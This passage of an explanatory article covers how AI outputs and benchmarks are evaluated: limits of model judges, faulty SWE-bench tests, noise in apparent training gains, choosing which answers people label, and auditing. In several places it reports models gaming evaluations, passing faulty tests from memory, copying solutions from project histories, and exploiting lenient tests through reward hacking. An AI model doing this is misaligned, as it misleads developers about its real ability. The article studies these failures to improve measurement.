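The correction applies to the average, not to individual verdicts. In the example, the checker passed about 400 errors among the 10,000 outputs, and nobody knows which ones they are. If the checker supplied the reward, the model would still be rewarded for all 400. Training also changes the kinds of mistakes a model makes, so an old audit may not apply to a new version. A developer who audited 50 versions would need 10,000 labels, or 200 per version, however many outputs each version produced.

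### When a judge can at best halve the work

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, worked out how much any correction of this kind can save. Let *b* be the share of a model's outputs that are really right, and *a* the share on which the judge's verdict is correct. Their theorem is:

If 0.5 ≤ a ≤ b, then ρ² ≤ 0.5

The judge can multiply the effective number of human labels by at most 1/(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true ones. In this case the limit is 2, so a judge that is no more accurate than the model it judges can at best halve the number of human labels needed, even if it gives unlimited verdicts.

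This is because such a judge makes at least as many mistakes as the model, which makes the model's errors hard to count. In the first row of the table, the model is wrong on 7% of outputs and the judge on 9%, and even with tuning the judge adds only as much information as four more human labels. The most useful judge allowed by the theorem would catch every error and wrongly flag an equal number of correct outputs. If 7% of outputs were wrong, each human label used with that judge would be as informative as 1.86 labels without it.

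The theorem covers yes-or-no verdicts, human labels from a uniform random sample, and estimates that are right on average for any model. It also assumes that judging a task is about as hard as doing it. Other sampling methods might do somewhat better, but when Dorner and colleagues sampled separately within groups of questions, the judge still rarely cut the number of human labels needed by more than half. In their main tests, on a multiple-choice exam and a chatbot benchmark, the reduction exceeded half only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama-2-7B.

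A high rate of agreement with people is a poor measure of a judge's usefulness. If 7% of outputs are wrong, a judge that passes everything agrees with people 93% of the time but catches no errors. A weak judge can also rank models in the wrong order. GPT-4 answered 84% of the exam questions correctly. If its answers served as the key, GPT-4 would score 100% and a perfect model would score 84%. An exam key written by doctors who share a false belief would also mark correct answers wrong.

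The limit is much higher for a mechanical check when checking is much easier than solving. In a more general version of the result, a judge that makes ε times as many mistakes as the model can multiply the value of human labels by up to 2/ε. If the judge makes a hundredth as many mistakes as the model, it can multiply that value by up to 200. A proof checker, or a program that compares an answer with 77, can easily be that accurate about the question it was built to answer.

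Software tests may not replace much human review if the question is whether people would accept the code, because tests can run perfectly without measuring that. METR found that maintainers would reject about half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests. Suppose 60% of changes pass, half of those are acceptable, and all changes that fail are unacceptable. Then the squared correlation (ρ²) between passing and being acceptable is about 0.29, so the tests reduce the number of maintainers' reviews needed to estimate the share of acceptable changes, at a given precision, by about 29%.

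### Two benchmarks and their faults

Checking answer keys or tests is a good use of human time, but hard to do well, even with a large budget. In 2024, OpenAI paid for an unusually thorough check of SWE-bench, the collection of real software problems that METR later used.

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how 93 professional developers screened 1,699 problems, with three reviewing each one. They flagged 61.1% of the problems for tests that might reject valid solutions and 38.3% for vague descriptions. In one problem, a function ignored a user setting, and the tests accepted a fix only if it printed the exact warning that programmers had agreed on in a discussion the model couldn't see. OpenAI removed the 68.3% of problems in which at least one reviewer found a serious fault, and chose 500 of the rest. GPT-4o's score rose from 16% on the original benchmark to 33.2%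 on SWE-bench Verified. Some of that rise may have come from easier problems, but scores also rose among problems of similar difficulty.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports another check, eighteen months later, of 138 problems that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4%. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need, such as a function name that was not in the description. In another 18.8%, they tested features missing from the description.

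That makes about 82 faulty problems, or 16% of the whole benchmark, even if the other 362 were all sound. Epoch AI, a research group, had earlier estimated the share at 5% to 10%. If nobody could solve those 82 properly, a perfect model would score about 84%, and the best models had already reached 80.9%.

Some models were also passing faulty tests from memory. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one of them, its written reasoning included the name of a setting that the tests required but the description didn't, and the software version that had introduced it. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question models from three companies, and all the models could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of some problems. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead.

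OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdrew that recommendation after only months, estimating that about 30% of the 731 public problems in SWE-Bench Pro were broken. The best models' pass rate on those problems had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An earlier, separate audit, *SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, covered the whole set and judged 15% to 24% of the problems unsolvable.

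As models improve, faulty benchmark problems account for a larger share of the remaining failures. If 5% of problems are impossible, they account for 10% of failures when a model fails half of all problems, and 50% when it fails a tenth of them. An answer key that was good enough to train or test last year's model may therefore need more checking for this year's. Besides lowering scores, a faulty test used in training withholds reward from correct work and rewards a model for guessing or remembering the expected function name.

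### Gains by a model that never trained

Tests can show false progress even when the answer key is sound. In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on its own answers for three rounds and ran the same tests on an untrained copy. Any apparent improvement in the untrained copy had to be measurement error.

The untrained copy answered each of 200 mathematics problems once per test, and appeared to learn six problems and forget nine between two tests. The model was set to give its most probable answer each time, but servers process many requests together, which slightly changes the calculations. When the researchers sent the requests one at a time, the number of problems whose mark changed between right and wrong fell from 16 to 4.

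A common measure of new ability, the share of previously unsolved problems that a model solves after training, showed a larger false gain. A problem counted as unsolved if the model gave no correct answer in 128 attempts. The untrained copy "newly solved" 7 of 25 such competition problems, or 28%. This can happen by chance. A problem that the model solves on average once in 200 attempts has a 53% chance of looking unsolved after the first 128 attempts, and then a 47% chance of being solved in the next 128, with no training in between.

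All seven problems had exactly one correct answer, so requiring two removed the error for that pair of tests. Even with that requirement, 5.8% of unsolved problems appeared newly solved across 110 comparisons of the untrained model with itself. Xu and colleagues eventually pooled eleven tests of the untrained model, which gave 1,408 attempts per problem, and ran a statistical test on each problem. With this method, the untrained model showed no improvement in any of eleven checks.

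By that stricter standard, training on a stronger model's solutions improved 8 to 11 of the 22 problems that the original model almost never solved. Training on the model's own answers improved at most two, whether those answers were selected by majority vote or with the answer key. The experiment was short and used one family of models, and the difference was not statistically significant on the ten problems that the original never solved. Gains in overall accuracy also hid losses on individual problems. On a larger set of 1,163 problems, the model trained on answers selected with the key gained 5.6 points in accuracy but failed 106 problems that the original had solved, compared with about 8 expected from measurement error.

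Most of these controls needed no new human labels, only more careful use of existing answers. But those answers have to come from outside the training loop. In one reinforcement learning run by Xu and colleagues, the accuracy of the model's majority vote on its training problems rose from 77.9% to 85.1%, while the share of its test answers cut off for running too long rose from 47% to 96%. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) followed another self-training system for 15 rounds. The system's accuracy on separate problems peaked in round 4 and then declined, and none of four common internal measures, such as output variety, gave a clear warning.

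### Which answers should people label?

If people can label only some of the training problems, which ones they choose matters a great deal. In *When Self-Belief Misleads*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied RLVR in which most problems have no answer key, so the model's most common answer is used instead. With no true labels, the models improved at first and then collapsed because training reinforced wrong majority answers. When the researchers removed the problems with wrong majority answers, training became stable.

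They measure how much a true label would change training by comparing the GRPO advantages with and without it:

Gap = √(sum over the group of (true advantage − advantage from the majority answer)²)

Suppose five of eight answers to a problem are 37 and three are 7, and the right answer is 7. The majority vote rewards the five wrong answers and penalizes the three right ones. Using the true label instead reverses every advantage, so the gap between the two sets of advantages is 5.66, the largest possible for a group of eight. If the other three answers are wrong too, the true label makes every advantage zero, and the gap is 2.83. The label is more useful in the first case because it also gives the model correct answers to learn from.

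Nobody can calculate the gap without knowing the correct answer, so CARE trains two small networks to estimate it from features such as how much the model's answers vary and how long they are. CARE keeps the majority answers that look reliable, sends the problems with the largest expected gaps for labeling, and drops the rest. The table shows average accuracy on six sets of mathematics problems for three sizes of Qwen3 model.

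| True labels | 1.7 billion parameters | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.2% | 32.0% | 36.5% |
| 20%, chosen at random | 22.9% | 32.2% | 35.5% |
| 20%, chosen by CARE | 25.7% | 37.1% | 43.6% |
| 100% | 26.7% | 41.1% | 44.6% |

With a fifth of the labels, CARE got between 55% and 88% of the benefit of labelling everything, while the same number of random labels brought almost none. This comparison overstates the importance of choosing the right problems to label, because the two methods also treated the other 80% of problems differently. The random method kept every wrong majority answer on those problems, while CARE dropped many of them. A method that chose labels using the true gaps, which no real developer would know, still did worse than CARE because it too kept the wrong majority answers on unlabelled problems. All the methods that Wang and colleagues compared with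 CARE improved when they trained on the labelled problems alone.

The labels also came from an existing answer key, so training never had to pause while a person solved a problem. Labels produced by people during training would be slower and sometimes wrong.

Labels chosen this way are unsuitable for measuring how often the majority answer is wrong, because the method picks problems where that answer is probably wrong. A developer needs a separate random sample to measure this error rate, and should keep that sample out of training.

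### Auditing work beyond the auditor's ability

All of these calculations assume that the human labels are correct. Dorner and colleagues point out that their limit applies to any biased evaluator, including people who know less than the model. Suppose 2% of a model's outputs are wrong, and an auditor misjudges 5% of both the correct and the incorrect outputs. She will report an error rate of about 6.8%, mostly because she marked correct outputs as wrong. Reading more outputs will make her more confident in that estimate without bringing it closer to 2%.

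If her own error rates are known, she can correct for them:

True error rate = (reported rate − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

If an auditor flags 6.8% of outputs, catches 95% of errors and wrongly flags 5% of correct outputs, the true error rate is (6.8% − 5%) / (95% − 5%) = 2%. A developer can measure the auditor's two rates by mixing in forecasts that have already resolved, or programs with known bugs, and seeing how often the auditor gets them right. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) uses the same two rates in its estimates for language-model judges and allows them to differ between kinds of output. When errors are rare, the corrected estimate is sensitive to small mistakes in these rates. If the auditor wrongly flags 6% of correct outputs on new work instead of 5%, the same 6.8% implies a true error rate of 0.9%. New work is also likely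 to be harder than the cases with known outcomes, so the auditor's rates may differ.

Outcomes can also give people something easier to judge than the work itself. Someone who can't follow AlphaGo Zero's moves can still see who won, and specialists could vet the formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis without reading the proof. But if a long-term policy's only outcome is decades away, an auditor who can't follow the reasoning behind it has no result or formal statement to check instead.

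AI can do some of the auditing, but it seems to miss some of the faults it is meant to find. For SWE-Bench Pro, OpenAI's agents ran tests and inspected code for 286 suspicious problems, and a researcher made the final decision on each. This process found 200 broken problems, while separate reviews by five engineers per problem found 249. The largest disagreement was about tests that let incomplete solutions pass. The engineers named this as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% in the agent-assisted review. The engineers may have been too strict, but if they were right, the agents were worst at noticing the faults that make reward hacking possible.

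### What an audit should sample

An audit has to include outputs the checker accepted as well as those it rejected. In the example with 10,000 outputs, checking only the rejected ones would show that a quarter were false alarms and lower the estimated error rate from 4% to 3%, but the true rate was about 7%. The estimate is most precise when the number of outputs sampled from each group is proportional to the group's size times its standard deviation. With 200 labels, that means sampling about 17 rejected outputs and 183 accepted ones.

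OpenAI's 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified covered only problems that a model often failed, so it was a good way to find tests that were too strict. METR examined code changes that had passed the tests, and found tests that were too lenient. Neither audit alone was enough to estimate how often the tests were wrong overall.

Rare cases need their own sample. If one output in 1,000 is dangerous, a random audit of 200 outputs has only an 18% chance of including one. A developer can use software to flag likely cases, then have people read all of those and a random sample of the rest. If people read one in 50 of the rest, each output they read counts as 50 in the estimate of how many outputs are dangerous. A single dangerous output in that sample would raise the estimate sharply, but it would also show that the software misses such cases.

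Auditors should also record what each error was about. Suppose the medical checker with 98% accuracy made all its mistakes on two drugs. An audit of 200 of its 10,000 verdicts would find about four of those mistakes, and the auditors would then know to check more verdicts about those drugs.

The measuring process needs tests too. Scoring an untrained copy of the model shows how much apparent progress is noise, and including work already known to be good shows how strict the reviewers are. METR did the latter with changes that the projects had accepted years before. Someone also has to read how the model reached its results. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, Artificial Analysis had dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its rankings because some models copied solutions from the projects' own histories. A copied solution passes the tests and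 may well satisfy a maintainer, so an auditor who sees only the finished code can't detect the copying.
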